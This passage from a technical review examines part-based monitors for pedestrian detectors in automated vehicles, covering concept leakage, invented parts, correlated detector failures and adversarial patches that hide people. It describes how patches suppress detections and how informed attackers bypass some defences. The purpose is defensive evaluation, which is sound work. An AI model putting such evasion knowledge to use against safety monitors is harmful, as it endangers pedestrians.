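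KITTI's labelling habits can strongly influence the detectors trained on it. When *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* tested detectors on the new KITTI labels instead of the old ones, the average precision of YOLOv8, which was trained on the old labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. That of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The new labels also cover distant objects that the original annotators left out on purpose, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of labelling mistakes.

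Fine-tuning also gives up one of the monitor's advantages. It has now learned the errors of SqueezeDet, and another detector may make different ones.

### Do the part scores still stand for parts?

KITTI has no part labels, so the fine-tuning data indicated only whether a box was false, and nothing in it tied the "leg" score to legs. A badly placed box usually still contains parts of the person, so even perfectly accurate part scores would be a poor guide to whether the box is well placed. Unless nearly all of the false pedestrian boxes were drawn where there was no person, the recall of 0.95 suggests that the scores came to carry information other than whether parts were present.

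Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model has beyond that of the best possible predictor with the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

The same test would work for the monitor. Someone would label the visible parts in a sample of KITTI crops and train a classifier to recognise false boxes from these labels alone. If the classifier were right 70% of the time and the monitor 85%, the 15-point difference would have to come from something other than the presence of parts.

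Leakage is common with joint training, the method that Keser and colleagues used. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in X-rays, giving each model just one of ten medical concepts. With joint training, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the jointly trained model's score for the concept must have contained information about the grade that the concept itself doesn't provide. With independent training, the error was 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as with the true values.

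Having few concepts may make matters worse, and five parts per class is very few for judging whether a box fits. According to one explanation in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), training encodes additional information in the scores when the concepts themselves can't represent it.

Even without fine-tuning, a score labelled "leg" may not depend on legs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of birds in images and measured how much the concept scores changed. Hiding the relevant part changed a score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model gave the same tail colour with the tail hidden, apparently because it inferred the colour from the head and body. The difference was larger for objects in COCO scenes,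 where hiding the relevant part changed the score by 0.144 and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.095.

Raman and colleagues also show mathematically that if a concept is strongly correlated with others, a model can predict it with few errors from the others alone. Human body parts are correlated in this way, since most pictures of a torso also show a head and an arm. In their experiments, training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the problem. For a person monitor, the training data would need many crops that show only legs or only a head.

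If the five scores mostly rise and fall together, they effectively measure one thing, which is how much the crop looks like a person. Such a monitor may still find errors, but it works like a second person classifier, and its part scores give a safety assessor a poor explanation of its decisions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to reduce each score to yes or no before the final classification. The scores then carry less hidden information, but accuracy may also fall. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with an extra channel beside the concepts can become much less accurate when they can use only the concepts. A monitor that judges box placement might have the same problem.

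### Part detectors that invent parts

A separate part detector can't leak information in this way, but it can detect parts that aren't there. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) measured this in *Hallucination in Object Detection* using DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 photographs that each show one bicycle. Annotators marked 22 parts in every photograph and recorded whether each was intact (60.5%), damaged (6%), absent (19.5%) or occluded (14%). If a part was absent or occluded, they drew a box at its most likely position.

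Kayhan and colleagues trained three detectors on the intact and damaged parts in 8,000 photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. The table shows how many of the present parts each detector found and how many of the missing parts it reported as present. A higher IoU means the reported box was closer to where the annotators expected the part.

| Detector | Present parts found (IoU ≥ 0.5) | Missing parts reported, IoU ≥ 0.5 | Missing parts reported, IoU ≥ 0.1 | Missing parts reported anywhere |
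|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | about 14% | 28% | 32% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | about 20% | 62% | 79% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | about 20% | 64% | 77% |

RetinaNet reported more than twice as many missing parts as Faster R-CNN, although their average precision was similar. Anyone who chose a part detector by average precision would overlook this difference, because invented parts with low confidence barely affect that score and the test used to measure it excluded missing parts.

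The figures probably overstate how often detectors invent parts. About 42% of the parts counted as missing were occluded, and some of these were partly visible or recognisable under a cover, such as a saddle in a plastic bag. Kayhan and colleagues also don't state a confidence threshold, and a stricter one would remove some of the detections. The bicycles all have a similar position and orientation, which makes the location of a missing wheel unusually easy to predict.

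An invented part can hide a false detection from the overlap rule. Suppose the person detector draws a box around a coat rack, and the part detector responds to the coat's outline by reporting a head where a head would normally be. The head lies inside the box, so the rule raises no alarm. A part invented at a random place would do less harm, because it would be less likely to fall inside the box. DelftBikes doesn't show how often this happens, because every photograph contains a real bicycle whose other parts could prompt the invention, and a coat rack offers fewer such cues. Still, the DelftBikes result fits the 2023 experiment, in which the part detectors found parts in most of the false detections.

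Later work shows that detectors rely on context. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) reports that they learn which objects usually appear together and in what positions. In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) blacked out either an object or its surroundings in COCO images. YOLOv3 classified the object correctly 4.7 percentage points more often when the object was hidden than when its surroundings were. Faster R-CNN depended less on context but still did far better than chance when the object was hidden.

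They also built small networks to tell pullovers from shirts in artificial images with other clothes around them. In training, each garment always appeared with the same neighbours, and one test swapped the neighbours between the two. In that test, a network that processed the whole image got every answer wrong, and one that cropped its internal features was right only 1.8% of the time. A network that received just the cropped object scored 87.9%, the same as without the swap.

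This supports the use of a crop in the monitor of Keser and colleagues, because the street scene outside the box can't cause the network to detect a leg. The margin they suggest could help the network recognise an occluded person, but it would also include some of the surrounding scene again.

Models for human pose make similar errors. *InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents videos of 398 people with limb differences and reports that existing models often predict complete limbs where a limb is absent or replaced by a prosthesis. In one case, a model put the missing wrist on the person's torso. *AJAHR* (2025) describes the same problem in models that reconstruct the body in three dimensions. Pose models are more prone to this than part detectors because they normally give a position for every joint, whereas a part detector can return nothing.

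Labelling absent parts explicitly can reduce the problem. In *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled each joint as biological, prosthetic or absent and trained several pose models on these labels. The best model recognised 85.9% of the absent joints in real photographs, but the smallest recognised only 27.7%. A vehicle with little computing power would be more likely to run a small model.

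## When the object detector and the part detector fail together

A part check improves safety only if it works for the people whom the object detector misses. The share of people whom the whole system overlooks is

P(missed and no alarm) = P(missed) × P(no alarm, given that the person was missed)

Suppose the object detector misses 5% of people. If the part check raises no alarm for 10% of those missed people, the system overlooks 0.5% of all people. If it raises no alarm for 58% of them, the system overlooks 2.9%, nearly six times as many. The 58% comes from Schwaiger and colleagues, whose check with a separate Cascade R-CNN part detector raised no alarm on that share of the COCO images with a missed person. This rate is per image, not per person, so it only serves as an illustration.

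A developer might test the part detector by itself, find that it overlooks 10% of people, and multiply 5% by 10%. This is correct only if the two detectors fail independently. For the general case, let M be 1 if the object detector misses a person and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the part detector finds no usable part of that person. Then

P(M = 1 and N = 1) = P(M = 1) × P(N = 1) + Cov(M, N)

The covariance is 0 if the failures are independent and positive if the detectors tend to fail on the same people. It equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, each of which is √[p × (1 − p)] for a failure rate p. If the object detector fails on 5% of people and the part detector on 10%, a correlation of 0.37 gives a covariance of 2.4 percentage points, which raises the joint failure rate from 0.5% to 2.9%. The part detector then fails on 58% of the people the object detector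 misses and 7.5% of those it finds, a difference that can't be seen from its overall failure rate.

A small correlation between failures matters more when failures are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that two components with the same small failure rate p fail together at a rate of about ρ × p + p², where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each component fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent, but about 11 times in a million if the correlation is 0.01.

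### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In a common-cause failure, a single condition disables several components that should back each other up. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Their 1986 experiment tested whether separately written software has a similar weakness.

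Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. Individually they were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California also failed on all 323, though they would probably have shared none by chance.

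The students made similar mistakes on difficult points, although as far as anyone knows they had not copied from each other. Several, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested a single, fairly small problem and that redundancy may still be worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

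Littlewood and colleagues explain the shared failures with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately developed programs both fail on this particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term is 0 only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 90% of people are easy to detect, with a 1% chance of a miss, and 10% are hard, with a 41% chance. The average miss rate is 5%. If two detectors have these miss rates and fail independently within each group, 1.7% of all people will be missed by both, rather than 0.25% (5% × 5%), because most of the misses come from the same hard group.

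An object detector and a part detector do different tasks, so people who are hard for one to detect needn't be hard for the other. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, show that different development methods make joint failures less likely, and that in theory joint failures can be rarer than if the versions failed independently. A pedestrian behind a parked car may be hard for the object detector and easy for the part detector, which needs only the head. A small, blurred pedestrian may have a recognisable outline but no recognisable hands or feet. Both cases reduce the covariance, while darkness increases it by making everyone harder to detect. Which effect is stronger depends on the scenes in which the system operates.

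### Shared errors in vision models

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. For two networks trained on the same letters, it was 0.71, and different starting values or an extra layer in one network made no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which both networks were most certain, so comparing the networks' outputs would have revealed almost none of the errors on those images. Some of these shared errors may have been labeling mistakes.

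Those networks had only two or three convolutional layers, so the figures don't carry over to modern detectors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested full-size object detectors in a driving simulator. They started with YOLOv8n on a central camera and added other models or cameras. The table shows the share of objects, averaged over images, on which all the versions made an error. It counts both missed objects and false detections.

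| Versions | Errors shared by all |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| With YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| With YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| With SSD | 15.3% |
| With RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| With FCOS | 7.8% |
| With four models of other designs | 4.4% |
| With a second camera, 30 cm to the left | 15.5% |
| With four more cameras | 9.7% |

YOLOv11n thus repeated about three quarters of YOLOv8n's errors, and FCOS about 40%. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated roughly 18% and 15%. Nagao and Machida conclude that combining different architectures covers more errors. SSD doesn't fit this pattern well, since it has a different design but adding it to YOLOv8n hardly helped. It was also the least accurate model, so a second detector probably has to be accurate as well as different. The comparison puts the extra cameras at a disadvantage, because the scoring used the objects in the central camera's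 view, and some of these were displaced or hidden in the side cameras' views.

Newer general models also share errors. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, had vision-language models point to the right button on a computer screen. Running GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model, a second time revealed only 17% of its wrong clicks. A cheaper model of a different kind revealed 61%, but also flagged more items. Finding buttons differs from finding people, though the gap resembles the one in 2023 between a second person detector and a part detector. Even separately trained models can make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents selected examples in which three of them gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but these don't show how often it happens.

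### What the two detectors have in common

The object detector and the part detector normally use the same camera image. Ferreira and colleagues list conditions that can degrade camera images, including defective pixels, noise, snow, fog and poor light. A black region around a pedestrian at night contains no evidence of a person or of a head. Motion blur can affect the part detector more than the object detector. A 10-pixel blur leaves much of the outline of a person 80 pixels high, but smears a head of about 11 pixels into its surroundings.

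It is unclear how often the two detectors fail together in such conditions. Schwaiger and colleagues report only overall results for COCO and Pascal VOC, without separate results for dark or blurred images. An average over everyday photographs could look acceptable even if the monitor never worked at night.

Shared training data can also cause both detectors to fail together. Schwaiger and colleagues used separate person and part detectors that differed mainly in their labels. The part detector still revealed far more misses than a second person detector did, so learning a different task evidently produces useful differences. But both detectors will be unfamiliar with anything missing from the training images, such as people in protective suits. Labelling errors can have the same effect. If annotators regularly overlook people in deep shade, both detectors learn to treat them as background.

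Joint training adds another way for the object and part detectors to fail together, because they share a backbone, the large section of the network that turns pixels into features. If fog or a software fault corrupts these features, both outputs get worse. Yet in results from 2023, the jointly trained detectors had higher alarm recall for missed people than the separately trained ones.

This is consistent because alarm recall depends on the quality of the part detector as well as on the correlation. Suppose the object detector misses 5% of people, and a separately trained part detector misses 20% of all people, with a correlation of 0.30 between the failures. The part detector then overlooks 72% of the people the object detector misses. If joint training halves the part detector's overall failure rate to 10% but raises the correlation to 0.35, it overlooks only 56% of the people the object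 detector misses. The monitor is therefore more useful even though the failures are more correlated.

The 2023 results therefore support joint training, but they are weak evidence that the two outputs fail independently. A safety case can use a joint detector's measured alarm recall for conditions like those in the test, but it can't multiply the failure rates of the two outputs as if they came from separate systems. It should also allow for a larger loss of recall when conditions change in a way that damages the shared features. The results for false detections suggest this dependence, since the joint detectors found a part in nearly every false box.

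### People who differ from the training images

Unusual clothing, posture or body shape can also make both detectors fail, although the effect on each may differ. A wheelchair hides part of the legs and changes the outline of the body but usually leaves the head, torso and arms visible, so a part detector might find a wheelchair user whom the object detector misses. Both detectors may miss a person wrapped in a blanket or curled up on the ground, because fewer parts are visible and both may have been trained mostly on people who stand, walk or sit.

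A person's missing leg causes no problem under the overlap rule, which accepts any part as support, but a stricter rule that required two legs would cast doubt on a correct detection. The part detector might also report a leg that isn't there, as pose models often do according to Du and colleagues. Their result doesn't show how often a person detector would fail to detect people with missing limbs.

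Average results can hide serious problems for a small group. In an invented example, wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in a test, the object detector misses 30% of them, and the part check raises no alarm for 90% of those misses. The system then overlooks 27% of wheelchair users. If the rate for everyone else is 2.9%, the overall rate is still only 3.1%. A test therefore needs enough people from each group and separate results for each. The results of the 2023 experiment are not broken down by group.

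Better hardware may not help here. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor or noise removal can't solve the problem of unfamiliar clothing, because the image itself is fine. Both detectors' training data need to include the missing kinds of people.

### Distance and the size of parts

Distance affects both detectors too, and simple geometry shows when parts become too small. An object of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

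h = f × H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres is 34 pixels high. A head 23 centimetres high covers less than 5 pixels. An object detector may still recognise the upright shape, but the part detector has very little to work with.

The smallest people in the 2023 test had boxes of 2,247 square pixels. A pedestrian's box of that size is about 80 pixels high if its width is 0.35 times its height. With the same camera, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 80 pixels high at a distance of about 21 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall would have to be within about 14 metres to appear at least that high.

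A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a reaction time of one second and another 14 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs about 28 metres to stop. At that distance, the adult is 61 pixels high and the box covers about 1,300 square pixels, well below the minimum in the test. The 2023 results therefore give no direct evidence that the monitor would work early enough for this car. Under the same assumptions, a car could stop within 21 metres only if it were travelling at about 42 km/h or less.

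The gap is much larger for trains. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 80 km/h needs almost 250 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. At that distance, the adult is 7 pixels high and the head about one.

A longer lens helps. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the person is 80 pixels high at 42 metres. But on an image 1,920 pixels wide, this reduces the horizontal field of view from about 88 to 51 degrees, so a child at the side of the road may be out of view. A sensor with more pixels avoids this loss but gives the networks more data to process. Shrinking the image before detection saves time but removes the extra detail.

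### Which differences help, and what they cost

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on the safety of autonomous vehicles, describes diversity as using components with different attributes to make common-cause failures less likely. How much this helps depends on how correlated the components' failures are. The kind of diversity that is useful for a part check therefore depends on which cause of shared failure one wants to address.

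A different architecture can reduce errors that come from a network's design, as FCOS did when Nagao and Machida combined it with YOLOv8n. The extra layer in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment was probably too small a change to do this. Developers can often use an existing detector, but the vehicle has to run a second network on every image. More models also disagree more often. In the simulator, the share of objects that every model got right fell from 80.6% with one model to 62.8% with five. A monitor that raised an alarm at any disagreement would interrupt the system more often, including when the main detector was right.

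Training the two detectors on separate images addresses gaps and labelling habits in a particular dataset, although two datasets may omit the same rare kinds of people. Separate training images had the clearest effect in the classification tests of Gottschalk and colleagues, but the networks' average accuracy on photographs also fell, from about 72% to 66%. A developer would have to pay for a second labelled dataset or divide the existing one, leaving each detector with fewer training images.

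Training can reward two networks for making different mistakes. In one test, Gottschalk and colleagues used this method to bring the correlation between the networks below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder version, with a correlation of around 0.5, improved the networks' combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. With all of these changes, both detectors still depend on the same image.

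Another camera can provide a different view of a partly hidden person and may keep working if dirt covers the first lens. In a test with computer-generated digits, Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a different viewing angle. The average correlation was only about 0.25, but the networks were also less accurate than those for letters. On a vehicle, a second camera requires more hardware, calibration and matching people between views, and it helps little if the whole street is dark.

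A different kind of sensor can help in the dark. Lidar measures reflections of its own laser light, so it doesn't need street lamps. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, proposed using several kinds of sensor in a safety system for orchard robots to reduce common-cause failures. The most robust method in the tests used lidar to find the bright reflection of high-visibility vests. It missed nobody within 4 metres and produced no false detections, but it worked only for people wearing such vests, so it would suit a closed workplace better than a public road.

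Diversity in the development process also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues describe how Airbus used separately developed software in several aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping the teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to find errors in the requirements. Similarly, two perception teams that don't talk to each other could both forget that passengers sometimes climb down onto the track.

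It is hard to prove that two detectors fail independently, however different they are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for perception. Suppose each detector fails in one case in 1,000, and both should fail together in at most one in a million. The correlation between their failures then has to be no higher than about 0.001, and confirming this takes several million labelled cases, about as many as testing the complete system directly.

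For less extreme targets, developers can avoid the assumption by measuring the second factor in the first formula directly. This means collecting examples of people the object detector missed and counting how many led to no alarm. If the true rate is 58%, an estimate from 1,000 missed people in separate scenes would usually be within three percentage points of it. Finding that many requires about 20,000 labelled people if the detector misses 5% of them. The result would hold only for similar conditions, so darkness, bad weather, long distances and wheelchair users would each need a separate sample.

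## Adversarial patches and part-based checks

Darkness, distance and unusual clothing make a detector fail by accident, but people can also cause errors on purpose. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Someone might hold it on cardboard or wear it on a T-shirt. In a hiding attack, the pattern lowers the person detector's score below the confidence threshold, so the detector reports no box. A human can still easily see the person in the picture.

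### Deliberate and accidental errors

A part check's average performance helps predict how it will handle accidental errors. If it raises no alarm for 58% of the missed people in a representative sample, it will probably fail about as often in similar scenes. But an attacker can try many patterns, keep one that works and reuse it, so a weakness that almost never matters in ordinary images can matter in every image of the attacker.

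Let s(x, δ) be 1 if the system neither detects person x nor raises an alarm when that person carries patch δ, and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, the risk is the average of s(x, no patch) over all people. With one, it is

average over x of [max of s(x, δ) over all permitted patches δ]

where "permitted" means within some limit on size, number and position. Testing a few patches gives only a lower bound on this risk, because the worst patch may be one that nobody tried. A test can therefore show that a defence is insecure, but an upper bound needs a proof.

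A part check might help because the patch covers only some of the body. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, argue that attackers have practical reasons to keep a patch small, since covering the face or most of the body would look strange. They also note that YOLO can recognise a person from the face or the lower body alone. If the patch is on the chest, a part detector may still find the head, and the overlap rule would raise an alarm for the unmatched part.

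But a patch can still affect a part it doesn't cover. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) explain in *Segment and Complete* that a small patch can change a detector's results for distant objects, because each feature deep in the network depends on a large area of the image. The same is true of ordinary part detectors. Schwaiger and colleagues tested their monitor on everyday photographs without patches, so their results don't show how often the head would still be detected under attack. Their joint detector is the better choice for accidental misses but may be the worse one against patches, because a patch that corrupts the shared features can disrupt detection of both people and parts.

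### Growing a region until the person vanishes

The check of Liang and colleagues needs no part detector. It runs the same person detector on larger and larger pieces of the image:

1. The program divides the image into 19 × 19 = 361 blocks and starts with the one that has the highest person score.
2. Until the detector finds a person, the program extends the region up, down, left or right, towards the blocks with the highest total person score.
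3. Once the detector has found a person, the program extends the region towards the most visually complex blocks, because a patch usually packs a lot of detail into a small space.
4. The detector runs again after each extension. If it found a person in the previous region but finds none in the larger one, the program raises an alarm.

When the image contains several people, a drop in their number triggers the alarm. Entropy measures complexity and equals −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of a block's pixels with a particular combination of brightness and average surrounding brightness. A plain grey wall has an entropy of 0, and a busy pattern has a high entropy.

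The check caught 95 of 100 attacked images, 48 of 50 with one kind of patch and 47 of 50 with another. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean images and took about 1.5 seconds per image. Without adjustment, it also caught all 20 images from another research group's attack, in which people wore patterned T-shirts.

The test is small, so zero false alarms in 100 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or roughly one false alarm every three seconds at 10 images per second. For the attacked images, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%, and it applies only to similar patches. None of the patches was designed to defeat this check, so the experiment falls far short of supporting the claim in the title.

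The check also assumes that a detected person never vanishes from a clean image as the region grows, which seems too strong. A person with a score of 0.52 in one region might score 0.48 in the next. The detector may mistake a coat sleeve for a person in a tight crop, then correctly drop it when a wider view shows the coat rack. In a crowd, small shifts in two boxes can make non-maximum suppression delete one of them. If each extension had a 0.5% chance of such a change and the region grew 20 times, almost 10% of clean images would cause an alarm. Testing a hundred clean images can rule out a rate that high, but not a rate of 1% or 2%, and the rate may well be higher than average in crowded scenes.

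Speed is also a problem, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of video frames or running several detectors in parallel, which would suit a surveillance camera better than a vehicle.

They also considered a much faster check that compares the number of faces with the number of detected people. They rejected it because someone can wear the patch on their back and turn away from the camera, leaving no face to count. The overlap rule is less vulnerable to this trick, since the back of the head and the legs remain visible.

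### DetectorGuard and its guarantee

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) offers provable protection for some objects against patches that hide them from a detector. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that looks for local evidence of any object, without classifying it or drawing a box. If a cluster of this evidence lies outside every detected box, the equivalent of an unmatched part, the system raises an alarm. It does not raise one for a box without local evidence, because the second network often misses real objects.

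The second network limits how many features a patch can affect. Each feature depends on a window of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring windows are 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, that is 64 of 2,304 features, or less than 3%. The network also sets negative evidence to zero, so the patch can erase evidence near itself but can't cancel evidence from elsewhere.

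To certify an object, the analysis places the patch at every permitted position, sets all the evidence it could affect to zero, and checks whether a large enough cluster remains inside the object's true box. If one always does, no pattern on the patch can hide the object without an alarm, even if the attacker knows the whole system. The guarantee has narrow conditions:

- The ordinary detector must find the object when there is no patch.
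- There is a single patch, which in the main tests measured 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the area of a 416-by-416 image.
- The system only has to raise an alarm or report a box that covers *part* of the object.
- The guarantee is about hidden objects, not invented objects or wrong classes.

Under these limits, a person 1.7 metres tall who appears 300 pixels high could carry a patch of about 18 by 18 centimetres. An A4 sheet would be too large. The third condition also leaves a gap in crowds, because a neighbour's box can account for the evidence of a hidden person behind that neighbour, as it can under the overlap rule.

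The table shows the results with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. The middle columns give the percentage of all annotated objects that the analysis could certify, depending on where the patch was. The confidence threshold was set so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean images (60% on COCO).

| Dataset | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object | Clean images with a false alarm | Average precision without / with DetectorGuard |
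|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 92.9 / 92.4 |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 73.6 / 73.4 |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 93.1 / 92.4 |

For someone wearing a patch, the most relevant column is the one for a patch on the object, where the guarantee covers only 2% to 8% of objects. The other objects aren't necessarily easy to hide, since a single unfavourable patch position prevents certification. Many are also tiny, as more than 44% of COCO objects and 15% of Pascal VOC objects are smaller than the patch. However, certification requires the true box, which is available only in testing, so a vehicle can't check whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian in front of it.

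Average precision drops by less than one point, but running both networks on one graphics processor roughly doubles the computing time, from 54 to 103 milliseconds per image on Pascal VOC. A second processor avoids almost all the delay. Lowering the threshold for local evidence would certify more objects and cause more false alarms.

The proof doesn't apply to the part check of Schwaiger and colleagues, whose detectors don't similarly limit how far a patch's effect can spread. A part detector that uses small windows might allow a similar proof, but it would probably also miss more parts.

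### Part-based classifiers under attack

In image classification, *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares the parts found in an image with those expected for the predicted class. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts the two sets share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. If a classifier reports a bird (head, claw, wing, tail) but the part detector finds a wheel, a handle and a seat, the similarity is 0 and the system raises an alarm. The check works less well for classes with many parts in common, such as cats and dogs.

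At one setting, UnMask caught 96.75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9.66% of clean images. Half the test images were attacked, so about 91% of the alarms were correct. If only one image in 1,000 were attacked, about 1% of the alarms would be correct. The attacks were designed without knowledge of the check.

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) uses parts to make the classifier itself harder to fool. One network outlines the parts of an object, and a very small second network names the object from these outlines alone. The attacks changed every pixel slightly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so they weren't patches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for an ordinary classifier and for the version of the part-based model that summarises each part as a box, both trained on attacked images.

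| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Part-based, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Part-based, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 90.6 | 90.8 | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Cityscapes (human or vehicle) | 96.7 | 97.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| Pascal-Part | 80.2 | 88.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |

The gains under attack are substantial, at about 16, 11 and 17 percentage points, but the part-based model still got three quarters of the attacked PartImageNet images wrong. With another training method, the gain was mainly on clean images, at about 12 points for PartImageNet, compared with 1.5 under attack. Part labels accounted for most of the gain on clean images but didn't improve accuracy under attack.

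In the examples Sitawarin and colleagues show, successful attacks changed the labels of most parts but left their shapes and their separation from the background largely intact. This is mildly encouraging for the overlap rule, which needs only some part in the right place. But these attacks aimed to change the object's class, and an attack meant to hide the parts might damage their shapes more.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset*, by Li and colleagues, adds that researchers had tested such classifiers only on small datasets with part labels. It also says that the reported robustness of one, ROCK, may be too high because one of its steps obstructs the usual attacks. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) did test part-based classifiers against patches and found them more robust than standard networks. Combining their output with a standard network's raised accuracy on clean images to 93% but lost some of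 the robustness. A developer who merges part evidence into the main detector could face the same trade-off.

### What to test before claiming security

A defender first has to specify the size, number and position of the patches the claim covers, and what the attacker is assumed to know. The most important test is against an attacker who knows about the check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *ADC* that such attackers have evaded related checks on scene context.

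Ideally, someone other than the developers runs this test. Liu and colleagues' defence, Segment and Complete, finds patches and blacks them out before detection. In their own tests on COCO with 100-by-100-pixel patches, average precision was 45.0 against uninformed attackers and 44.0 against informed ones, compared with 14.4 without the defence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, that informed attackers could easily bypass it. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that Segment and Complete helped against only one of three hiding attacks.

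Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Informed attackers substantially weakened many of the defences, although a few remained fairly effective. The defences included DetectorGuard but no check based on body parts. With YOLOv3 and one patch, DetectorGuard raised average precision for people from 32.2 to 68.5, while the best defence without a robustness proof reached 87.4. With two patches, DetectorGuard scored 68.3. This comparison may underrate DetectorGuard, because it mainly responds by raising an alarm, which average precision does not measure well.

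Accuracy at locating patches can also mislead as a measure. In the same benchmark, the defence that located patches most accurately wasn't the one that best protected the person detector. For a part check, the relevant figure is the share of attacked people for whom the system produces neither a correct box nor an alarm. Tests should break this figure down by patch location (chest, back or legs) and by whether the part detectors are separate or joint.

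The patches also need to be varied. Segment and Complete left average precision at only 4.2 for one kind of patch that it hadn't been trained on. Retraining on a broader collection that still excluded that kind raised it to 71.3. Another defence improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. Zheng and colleagues have published 94,000 attacked images for such tests, but *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still describes the lack of patch datasets as a significant limit on developing defences.

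Tests with printed patches are also necessary. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch at several distances, angles and light levels. The attacks were strongest at close range, and the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. One defence that had done well on digital images did poorly on printed patches because it often mistook people for patches. The clean test images should therefore include crowds and people in boldly patterned clothes. A developer needs about 3,000 independent clean images with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

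A defender has to repeat the attack tests whenever the system changes. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of training YOLOv10 on patches and then making new patches against the retrained detector. Training helped, but the detector recovered only part of its normal performance against the next round of patches.

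## From an alarm to a safety function

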